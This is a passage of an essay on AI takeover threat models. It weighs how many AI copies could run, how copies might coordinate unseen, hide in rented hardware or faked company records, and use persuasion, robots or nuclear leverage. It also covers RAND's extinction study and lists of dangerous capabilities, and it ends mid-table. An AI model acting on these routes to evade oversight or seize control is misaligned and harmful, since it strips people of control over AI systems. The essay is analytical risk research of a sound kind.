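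Developers have since bought or rented much more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025, about half of them for research and training. If it had used them all to run AI workers at the efficiency Epoch assumed, it would have had about 25 million workers. The world's AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would have supported around 220 million. Karnofsky's copies work around the clock, so they are equivalent to 950 million workers on this eight-hour measure. On Epoch's central estimate, all the AI chips on Earth would have supplied less than a quarter of the workforce that he assumes for one developer.

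Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models the chips in more detail and finds that those it counts could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, running a model like Kimi K2.6. At human thinking speed, this equals 60 million to 2.4 billion people who never rest. At GPT-5's slowest rate on METR's tasks, the lower figure drops to under 2 million. Much of the range comes from how much text the model has to keep in view. An AI running a long, complicated plan would have to keep a lot, so it would probably be nearer the low end.

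The number of copies would grow quickly after the first day. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for a million copies of an AI would pay for 100 million within two years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Karnofsky's figure therefore looks much too high for the day a human-level AI first appears, but not for a few years later.

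### Models that think for longer

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect fewer copies on the first day in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each task (inference scaling). If they reach human level mainly by letting the model compute 100 times longer, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies. That number would fall to tens of thousands.

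Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, a developer would need about 27 times as much inference per task to match the benefit of ten times more training through inference alone, and could run only about 1/27 as many copies. The first human-level AI might cost more to run than the people it could replace. That would give governments and safety researchers time to study it while it was still rare.

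This weakens Karnofsky's first premise but doesn't refute it, because falling prices would eventually make the copies cheap. Developers can also train a new model to reproduce what the old one worked out slowly, so that it gives similar answers with less thinking. The scarcity of copies would therefore be temporary, and it would help people only if they used that time.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of copies matters little. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI could be far more capable than any human, so one running instance need not correspond to one person. They also argue that a superintelligence could use the computers, factories and laboratories people have already built until it had made its own. They expect that soon after an AI becomes able to take over with a million instances,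 at least a million will be running. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025.

Their first point is about superintelligence, so it doesn't help to show that human-level AI would be enough. An AI no better than a skilled person would need many copies of itself to take over. Their second point supports Karnofsky, but they compare AI to calculators and speech recognition, which became cheap soon after they first worked. In Ord's scenario, AI takes longer to become cheap.

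### Whether the copies would act together

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate. He suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to one another. A commenter replied that an overseer could also pose as an AI and ask about the plans. The commenter thought that nearly every method that would let AIs trust one another would also help people supervise them. The commenter added that companies will use AI to watch their AI and can examine the inside of their own models, whereas AIs with different owners have no obvious way to examine each other. Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective supervision for granted, and that his post is only about what AIs could do if they were trying to defeat humanity.

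The objection is stronger against an alliance of different models than against copies of one model. Copies share the same trained parameters, so they probably share any goals that training produced. Each copy could also guess what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place, which would let them coordinate without sending messages that an overseer could read. This suits a simple plan, such as "wait until the military depends on us", but a complicated plan needs someone to assign the work. The copies' goals may also diverge if they depend on each copy's instructions and experiences.

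If only one developer's AI rebelled, there would be far fewer rebelling AIs. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the most computing power of the five leading developers, by Epoch's median estimate, but that was at most about 12% of the world's AI chips. Even if every copy on those chips rebelled, people would still have most of the world's AI on their side. In response to the idea of a balance of power, Karnofsky argues that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. But this response works only if AIs from rival companies join together, which is the least supported part of his argument.

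Another commenter compared the AIs to a slave population and pointed out that slave revolts have usually failed, partly because owners expected them and took precautions. But companies that rely on AI to write their security software and monitor their other AI would be doing something close to asking enslaved people to design the locks and watch each other, which slaveholders did not usually do.

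### Hardware that people can switch off

Karnofsky accepts that once the danger was obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers, do research and eventually build weapons. They could use persuasion, money or blackmail to get people to buy it, so that it officially belonged to humans. They might instead break into a company's servers and fake the records, so that the AIs appeared to managers to be working on the company's business. If AIs already operated many military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

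He also considers a world that keeps human-level AI rare as a precaution. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Most of the world's computers would be available, and a single escaped AI could copy itself onto them with little competition from other AIs. Keeping AI rare would protect people only if the computers were also secure.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Either the developer or the cloud company could therefore end a rebellion in the data centre, if either noticed it. But an AI with money and a false identity could rent hardware too. Karnofsky points out that customers don't usually have to show up in person.

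Karnofsky's claim that a modest property could house a huge population of AIs is possible, but it requires either that each AI need as little compute as the favourable end of Epoch's range suggests or that prices fall for several more years. Epoch's central estimate implies about 15 AI workers per H100. A million workers would then need around 69,000 H100s, which at OpenAI's average power use would draw 75 megawatts, as much as roughly 60,000 American homes. A cloud company would notice a customer that large, but might mistake it for an ordinary AI firm. Ten thousand workers would fit on fewer than 700 H100s, and an order of that size would attract much less attention. At the favourable end of Epoch's range, 1,600 H100s would be enough for a million workers.

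He does not think the base would have to remain secret, because the AIs might acquire enough allies and weapons that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. To reach that point, however, the AIs would have to do much more than copy themselves.

### Numbers against quality

Even with a safe base, the AIs would have to turn their numbers into victory. A simple game shows when many weak AIs can beat a few strong ones. Alice has N weak AIs, and Bob has one strong AI. In each round, every one of Alice's AIs has a probability p of stealing one coin from Bob, while Bob's AI has a probability q of stealing C coins from Alice. On average Alice takes Np coins a round and Bob takes Cq, so Alice comes out ahead when

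N > Cq / p.

If each of Alice's weak AIs has a 1% chance of taking a coin, and Bob's strong one has a 50% chance of taking 20, Alice needs more than 1,000 AIs to take more coins than Bob on average. Neither approach is always better. With about 1,000 AIs, Alice takes close to ten coins almost every round and gradually reduces Bob's supply, but a lucky start for Bob could leave her unable to pay for her AIs.

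This conclusion depends heavily on the rules, under which all the AIs act at the same speed, everyone sees each attempted theft, and the weak AIs' attempts are independent. Hidden information would favour the strong AI, which could set traps that the weak ones failed to recognise. A takeover attempt would probably depend on hidden information more than on anything else.

How allies' abilities combine matters even more. One version of the game gives each AI an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and adds the ratings of AIs that cooperate. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 can expect to win 0.6% of games against one rated 1,900. If two players rated 1,000 could add their ratings, they would win 64%. But ratings don't add up this way in chess, where two beginners who discuss their moves still play like beginners. Having more AIs helps most with work that divides into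 separate pieces, such as running thousands of businesses, and least when success depends on one very good plan.

Karnofsky's AIs, however, are about as skilled as the people they fight. The game therefore supports his argument to the extent that the larger side has the advantage when the two are evenly matched in skill. But the comparison has to include the AI that people still control and the armies, factories and legal powers that people start with.

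### Three conquests by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses cases in which the smaller side won to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly. If so, an AI would not need to outnumber humanity or be far more capable to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital and retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting after promising to come in peace, and ruled through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. His opponents were richer and had more cannons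 in several battles.

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had gained from earlier expeditions. Pizarro's plan, for example, resembled Cortés's, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. But the conquerors knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

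The Spaniards had help from local allies and epidemics, as readers of Bostrom's book pointed out. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up around 1% of his army. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a plague. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also cites divisions within the empires, along with firepower, horses and the conquerors' boldness. After commenters on his essay raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later read three long histories and withdrew the limitation.

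Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer, because neither plague nor civil war helped him succeed. Kokotajlo says he looked for a third case because he expected one to exist, and found Afonso that same morning, which makes it harder to dismiss the examples as hand-picked. But Afonso wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than the empires behind them are to govern. He also had better ships, local allies and more support from home than the other two. So none of the three cases shows a small force taking lasting control of a whole empire without either disease or internal war.

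Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months, but the Spaniards then fought rebellions and each other for decades, and they did not fully control the region until 1572. An AI might be most vulnerable during a similar period, when people would know what was happening and could still reverse it. The Spaniards could also draw on ships, weapons and settlers from a continent that the Incas could not reach, whereas an AI's opponents would be able to reach its chips and power stations from the beginning.

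The conquests show that an attacker can win without being more powerful than all its opponents combined, as long as it can keep them from uniting. To estimate how often such attempts succeed, we would also need a count of the small expeditions that failed, and Kokotajlo offers only his impression that there were few.

### A slight advantage in persuasion

Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy resembles a more recent argument that an AI could take over if it were only slightly more persuasive than people. Its supporters point to Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler, who gained control of large states with human abilities. An AI could look for ambitious people like them, advise many at once and focus on those who made progress. It could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. A dictator who depended on its advice could then order people to build whatever the AI needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

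A likeable AI might also achieve a lot without any dictator. Suppose an engineer, a security specialist and a political organiser each trust the same AI but have never met. The AI could bring them together and help them cooperate, even if it was no cleverer than they were. Staff at AI companies would be especially valuable to it, because those companies' software runs nearly everywhere. Some users have already become so attached to chatbots that they act against their own interests. But these people are probably more vulnerable than average, so they are poor evidence of how a defence minister would respond.

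The argument faces several objections. Evolution has long rewarded persuasion in humans, so it may be one of the last abilities in which AI overtakes us. People also react to being manipulated. Rivals, journalists and voters start to resist a new movement once it seems threatening, whereas a security flaw in a computer stays open until someone fixes it. The dictators were also lucky, and nobody has counted the equally ambitious people who failed. An AI that backed hundreds of candidates would not have to rely on one person's luck, but any of them could expose it.

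The examples also concern single countries. Napoleon and Hitler both lost to coalitions of other states. A slight advantage in persuasion might let an AI gain control of one government, but a takeover would require it to prevent or defeat such a coalition. An AI that still depended on human workers might use its influence to convince people that AI was safe and that they should automate faster, which would lower the takeover level for a later attempt.

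### AI less able than humans

Some people suspect that an AI could take over while still less able than humans. They argue that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation, because nothing about evolution required us to be cleverer than that. Likewise, they expect the first AI that can defeat us to be only just capable enough, and they expect the required ability to fall as people hand over more control.

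This is a reasonable argument that the first dangerous AI will be near the takeover level, but it doesn't show that this level is below human ability. Critics also doubt that progress is so gradual. Evolution moved in tiny steps, but developers often use several times as much computing power for a new model as for the last one, so it could be well past the takeover level at once. They add that improving an AI probably takes less ability than defeating humanity, so an AI could make itself more capable before it could win, and would have good reason to. The reply is that self-improvement might level off before the AI was much more capable than it needed to be.

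The best argument that an AI of slightly less than human ability could take over is that it could displace workers without a fight. Most workers could not compete with a system that was nearly as able as a typical professional, ran on $15 of electricity a day, never took a break and had to learn each job only once before its owner made a million copies. Sceptics answer that companies and governments would adopt it slowly and unevenly, and that more capable AI would arrive in the meantime. They may be right about the timing, but slow adoption would still move decisions from people to machines. People's ability to take those decisions back would then depend more on how many jobs they had kept than on how intelligent the AI was.

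## The argument that takeover would require far more

Sceptics argue that an AI would need to be far more capable than humans to take over, because an AI that displaced most workers would still depend on the people who run power stations and would face governments with nuclear weapons. They add that one AI would have to outdo specialists in every field that matters, and that many takeover scenarios rely on technologies that may be extremely hard to invent.

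### Power stations, chip factories and repair crews

An AI that killed the people who supply its electricity and spare parts would soon stop running, as in the earlier test case of an AI that released a pathogen. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI would need machines that can do all of this work before it could rule a world without humans.

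That requirement helps explain why earlier accounts of takeover, particularly Yudkowsky's, relied on molecular nanotechnology: microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. An AI with such machines could prepare in secret within weeks, kill everyone at once and move its own computation out of the data centres. An AI with only ordinary robots would need factories, and Turchin expects people to see them being built and attack them. Until the AI could run elsewhere, it would also depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or disconnect.

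He then describes a takeover that uses neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence. An AI gains power in one country and rules through a human figurehead, so that nobody abroad notices. It builds robots that build more robots, then attacks the other countries. He thinks building this robot economy might take around a year, even though it would have to grow about as large as today's world economy, and that chip factories would be the hardest part.

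If an AI needed a billion humanoid robots, a year looks much too short to build them. By 2025 the world had produced fewer than 100,000, and that number would have to double about 13 times to reach a billion. American manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, which suggests that factories devoted to making more factories could double in roughly two years. Good management by AI might reduce that to one year. Robots would also get cheaper with experience. In comparable industries, output has to double one to five times before costs halve, and halving the cost of robots would let their number grow twice as fast. On these assumptions, the AI would have its billion robots in two to eight years, and it would have to hide an enormous industrial boom for much of that time.

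But an AI wouldn't need robots at first, because people could work for it. It could guide ordinary manual workers step by step, so that they performed more like the best ones, and run their firms as well as the best-run firms. Suppose that guidance doubles each worker's output, better organisation triples it, and displaced office staff moving into manual work double the number of manual workers. Physical output would then rise twelvefold without any progress in robotics. All three factors are guesses, and many workers would resist such close direction, but even a much smaller gain would help an AI through the years before robots could replace people.

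The factories might not need to be secret either. Companies and governments would build a robot industry themselves to get cheap physical labour, so they would defend it instead of bombing it. RAND, an American research institute that advises on defence and other policy, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots already in use under a hostile AI's control. Turchin himself mentions a world with a robot in every home as one of the few alternatives to nanotechnology.

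Physical dependence is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that acts soon, but a much smaller one for an AI that can wait while people automate the economy. Sceptics reply that humans, unlike an AI, can live and fight without electricity. Humans as a species can, but modern cities need electric pumps for their water, so a government that cut the power for long enough to stop an AI running in many places would endanger a large part of its own population.

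### Opponents with nuclear weapons

An AI that used force would have to deal with nine nuclear-armed states. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* begins a planned series on how a state, company or individual might use advanced AI to dominate the world. Pimpale defines Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" more narrowly than Bostrom did. An actor has this advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to advance, and might plausibly be willing to do so.

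Nuclear deterrence is an obstacle to takeover. Under mutually assured destruction, each side expects the other to survive a first strike and do unacceptable damage in return, so neither attacks. According to Pimpale, this assumes that the victim's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, that enough of their weapons survive, and that the retaliation hurts something the attacker cares about. A new weapon gives a decisive advantage only if it makes at least one of these assumptions false, for example by destroying the other side's forces before they can launch or by stopping its missiles in flight.

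The attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 hidden launchers. The probability of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI that was merely better than human generals at planning such an attack might still be deterred. Pimpale also notes that a new weapon may fail in its first real-world use, and nobody could rehearse a first strike against a real opponent.

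AI might make the hidden forces easier to find. A World Economic Forum article (2018) describes how a more advanced system could combine drone footage, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary. Fear of losing its ability to strike back might lead a state to strike first, so an attacker could provoke a nuclear war even before its picture was complete.

A state with a military advantage must also be willing to use it. In the early Cold War, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union while this lasted. Eisenhower rejected the idea because so many people would die. Pimpale counts such reluctance as a limit on decisive advantage, since a weapon that an actor would never use cannot give it control. We have no reason to assume that an AI that wanted control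 would be equally reluctant.

An AI acting for itself also has no cities to lose. Governments that wanted to retaliate might not know which AI had attacked them, and its data centres might be in their own countries. Pimpale makes a similar point about terrorists and dictators, whom nobody can deter by threatening civilians. However, a nuclear war would also destroy power stations, chip factories and the trade that supplies them, so an AI that depends on these has good reason to avoid one. Deterrence would weaken as the AI came to depend less on the human economy, so this obstacle and the physical one would probably shrink together.

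The AI could instead try to control nuclear states from within. If it already directed a government, it would not need to defeat that government's weapons. It might be able to influence their use without access to the launchers. Experts at workshops described by RAND (2020) considered an AI that only advises leaders on escalation, and they disagreed about AI's effect on the nuclear balance. Some thought an AI able to upset the balance was too hard to build. Others thought it possible and wanted AI kept out of nuclear war altogether. A third group worried more about enemies tricking the AI, which could make war either more or less likely.

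Controlling one government is much easier than controlling all nine nuclear powers at once. Turchin points out that a secret adviser might be enough in a dictatorship, whereas in a democracy the AI might need a candidate who could win an election. Such different plans would be hard to complete at the same time. Any delay could let other AIs gain control of other countries, and the result might be several nuclear-armed AIs that deter one another, though this would still be a takeover.

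### One AI against many specialists

Some sceptics think no single AI could be good enough at everything needed to gain control of the world. They argue that it would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering, scientific research and running large organisations, while its rivals could each concentrate on one of these. No human comes near this standard. If the six skills were unrelated, only one person in 10¹⁸ would be in the top 0.1% at all of them. Talents do go together to some extent, so the true odds are better, but still very poor.

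These sceptics expect AI to specialise for the same reasons people do. A dedicated chess program easily beats a general language model at chess, and a relay team of a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the best triathlete. If AI follows this pattern, the leading system in each field will be a specialist, and the most general system will be something like a manager that passes work to the others. If that system rebelled, people could replace it without losing much. It might also have serious flaws that nobody had corrected because they did not affect its normal work.

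The comparison with people is weak in one respect, because a developer can train one model on every skill at once and then copy it, whereas a person has a single brain and a few decades to train it. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything that GPT-3 had not already mastered. Companies would also pay for many of the abilities on the sceptics' list, since running a multinational business requires strategy, persuasion, engineering and security. At least one defender of the specialisation argument accepts that a single AI may come to surpass every human at every task, but doubts that it would also surpass every specialised AI.

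He may be right about that, but a takeover doesn't require it. An attacking AI could use specialised programs much as a person uses a calculator. Several AIs with different strengths could also attempt a takeover together. Specialisation makes it less likely that one system could win alone, but a group's success would depend mostly on whether its members cooperated and whether the defenders had equally good specialists. As explained earlier, better-equipped defenders can make the takeover level rise over time.

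### Technologies that may be hard to invent

In many takeover scenarios, the AI invents something that no human can resist. Critics of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario say it requires four or five extremely difficult steps, including inventing microscopic factories from scratch. They doubt that an AI could complete these steps by calculation alone. If it had to experiment, it would need more time, some experiments would fail, and people would have more chances to notice what it was doing.

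Those who warn about AI have often been vague about how a takeover would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity (*How AI could put humanity at risk*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, dismisses the familiar scenarios as science fiction.

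Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published on July 7, proposes a way to make such disagreements more precise. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft close to the speed of light within a year or two. Such a claim depends both on how capable the AIs become and on how hard the technology is to develop. Epoch AI's researchers think that the rapid improvement of AI is quite plausible, but that almost nobody has studied the difficulty of the technologies. They suggest three steps:

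1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. An example is a space probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local material and launch them onward.
2. State what the AIs are like. One might assume that each can replace a remote worker and needs one H100 chip to run, and then specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

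The researcher then changes the assumptions to see how much the answer changes. A simple formula illustrates what this could reveal. Suppose a technology requires W years of skilled thinking and E rounds of physical experiment, each of which must finish before the next begins. If N AIs think at s times human speed, and each round lasts d years, the development time is roughly

T = W / (N × s) + E × d.

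If a project needs a million years of thinking and 40 rounds of experiments lasting three months each, a million AIs working at human speed would take 11 years to finish it, one for thinking and ten for experiments. If the AIs think 100 times faster, it still takes about ten years. If they work at human speed but design the experiments so well that 10 rounds are enough, it takes three and a half years. These numbers are made up, and real projects can do some thinking while experiments run. But in this example, having more AIs or faster ones helps much less than having AIs able enough to need fewer experiments. People who expect nanotechnology within a year or two have to believe that greater ability can greatly reduce the need for experiments, or that the experiments are very quick.

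Epoch AI knew of only one public example of the full approach, Damon Binder's work on energy after human-level AI. Binder designs a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and finds that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. This supports the expectation of very fast industrial growth. But Binder assumes the robots already exist, whereas an AI might need years to accumulate them, and energy alone would not enable a takeover.

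Epoch AI's researchers also answer the complaint that such forecasts never work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. The researchers admit that they picked successful cases. Another limitation is that both men showed something was possible but not how soon anyone would do it. Timing matters for a takeover because an AI would have to finish before people discovered it or a rival overtook it.

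Estimating the speed of a superintelligence is hard because we can't imagine its methods. Epoch AI proposes starting with a billion AIs at top-expert level. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much more capable AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, we still wouldn't know whether more capable AIs could.

A takeover might not depend on exotic inventions. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to develop technologies that people already foresee before it develops unknown ones, because the foreseen ones are easier. An actor with competitors would also have a strong incentive to use the first method that worked. He cites H. G. Wells as an encouraging precedent, since Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built them. The routes he plans to examine include drones, cyberweapons, social manipulation and the capture of industry,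 as well as nanotechnology. If he is right, we can learn little about the takeover level from the difficulty of nanotechnology, and researchers using Epoch AI's method should begin with technologies nearly within reach.

### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the best-known attempt to work out what an AI could do with existing or foreseeable means. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, setting aside whether it would try.

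They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three ways the team considered that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately include AI in its nuclear decisions. AI could deceive the people making those decisions with false political messages or falsified technical data. It could also gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems through their computers, if safeguards were weak. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use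 of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or broke into the systems.

Even an AI that launched every nuclear weapon would probably not cause human extinction. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer argues that people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome these constraints.

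A Lancet commission on global health threats, however, lists nuclear conflict and misuse of AI as the two dangers with "extinction potential" this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission emphasises that famine would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. That is a strong reason to expect an enormous number of deaths, but it doesn't by itself rebut RAND's argument that some people would survive.

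The RAND team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. However, he says a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to be almost completely lethal, and an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main difficulty would be finding and killing the communities that isolated themselves, for which the AI would need either human helpers or very capable robots. By that time, the people who maintained its power supply and data centres would be dead or in hiding.

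The report is more cautious than Vermeer's article. In the passage quoted by The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Humans also oversaw and carried out the attack in the report's pathogen scenario, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the scenario is not direct evidence of what an AI could do alone.

In the climate scenario, an AI would need greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, because people could survive ordinary carbon emissions by moving as far as the poles. Such gases exist, and some remain in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to direct chemical manufacturing on that scale and hide it from international monitoring, which nobody could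 do by accident.

The report describes the climate scenario as "a true extinction threat" and a possible falsification of the study's hypothesis, though it was unclear to the team how AI would help bring about the scenario. They also noted that several methods together could achieve more than any one of them, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

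RAND concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control of, or access to, the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

The team expected the attempt to fail if any one of these four were missing, and an AI that had them all would still face major practical constraints. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, and he calls the idea that AI might one day kill everyone "not absurd". He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and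 do more research on AI safety.

### Why extinction is a different bar from takeover

The team never examined whether AI could take over, although people often cite the study as evidence that it could not. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risks, makes this omission its main criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory. They show enough strength, and remove enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give in.

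Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the raid killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000. An attacker who wanted only obedience might succeed after killing about 0.01% of a population, whereas a pathogen that killed 99.99% would be a failure by RAND's standard.

The comparison understates how hard it is to force a surrender. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for days, so the bombing was only part of why the Dutch gave up. The Netherlands was also a small country facing a much stronger neighbour, and no state is that weak relative to today's AI. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army to end it. The example does support the more limited claim that an attacker can gain control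 of a population without coming close to wiping it out.

Most of what RAND requires of an AI changes when the aim is control.

| What RAND says extinction requires | What a takeover would require |
|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | The objective of gaining lasting control |
| Control of the systems that create the threat | Enough control of armies, industry or governments to prevent people from reversing it |
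| Persuasion and concealment | Persuasion, and concealment unless people hand over control knowingly |
| Operating without human maintainers | Human maintainers who keep working, or machines that replace them |

The last row makes the largest difference. An AI that keeps people alive doesn't need a way to reach isolated villages, and it doesn't need robots because it can make people run the power stations. Turchin likewise observes that an AI could rule the world by enslaving people, and that it needs independent robots only if it wants to rule without them. Most of the physical obstacles in RAND's study therefore apply to a mass killing but not to a takeover in which people continue to work.

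Assessments of loss of control list capabilities other than the means to kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing loss of control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. Gradual loss of control might require even less capability. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a slow weakening of human institutions and agency that would not require superintelligence or even human-level AI. It would become a takeover only if people could no longer reverse it.

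The same confusion affects numerical forecasts. One person who argues that specialisation makes any AI unlikely to gain control of the world puts the chance of human extinction at about one in a million per year for the next decade. Someone could accept that figure and still think a takeover is much more likely, because most people might survive it.

A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's reply objected that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The objection is fair if the study is judged only on the question it set out to answer. The Observatory answered that losing control makes extinction easier. An AI that already ruled could order one group to kill another, or have people build weapons for an invented reason, and it would have no deadline. In RAND's scenarios, the AI must hide from governments and attack people who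 are free to resist. If takeover comes first, those difficulties largely disappear, so the study may underestimate the risk of extinction as well.

Takeover still poses a problem that extinction does not. An AI that rules living people has to stay in power through strikes, revolts and changes of leadership, and it has to detect any group that builds a rival AI. It would need to be good at governing as well as at seizing power, and RAND had no reason to examine how hard governing would be.

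## Which abilities a takeover would require

An AI would need a wider mix of abilities to seize power and then govern than to only cause destruction. Several writers have listed these abilities. Their lists overlap a good deal, but the writers disagree on how strong an AI must be in each one and whether it needs them all.

### Three lists of abilities

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*, another post from her reading group:

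- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategising, for reaching distant goals despite opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons and means of surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could hack better than any living person would not qualify if the world's security experts working together could still defeat it.

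Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up a longer list of nine "dangerous capabilities" so that developers would know what to test for. They describe what a model can do, such as discovering flaws in software or convincing people to act unethically, but not how well it must do it. They also count harms much smaller than a takeover as extreme, including tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore be highly dangerous by their standard and still be far less capable than a takeover would require.

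In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) requires three properties of an AI that could take over. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. An AI with strategic awareness could judge, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

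| Ability | Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | AI development | Part of research and engineering |
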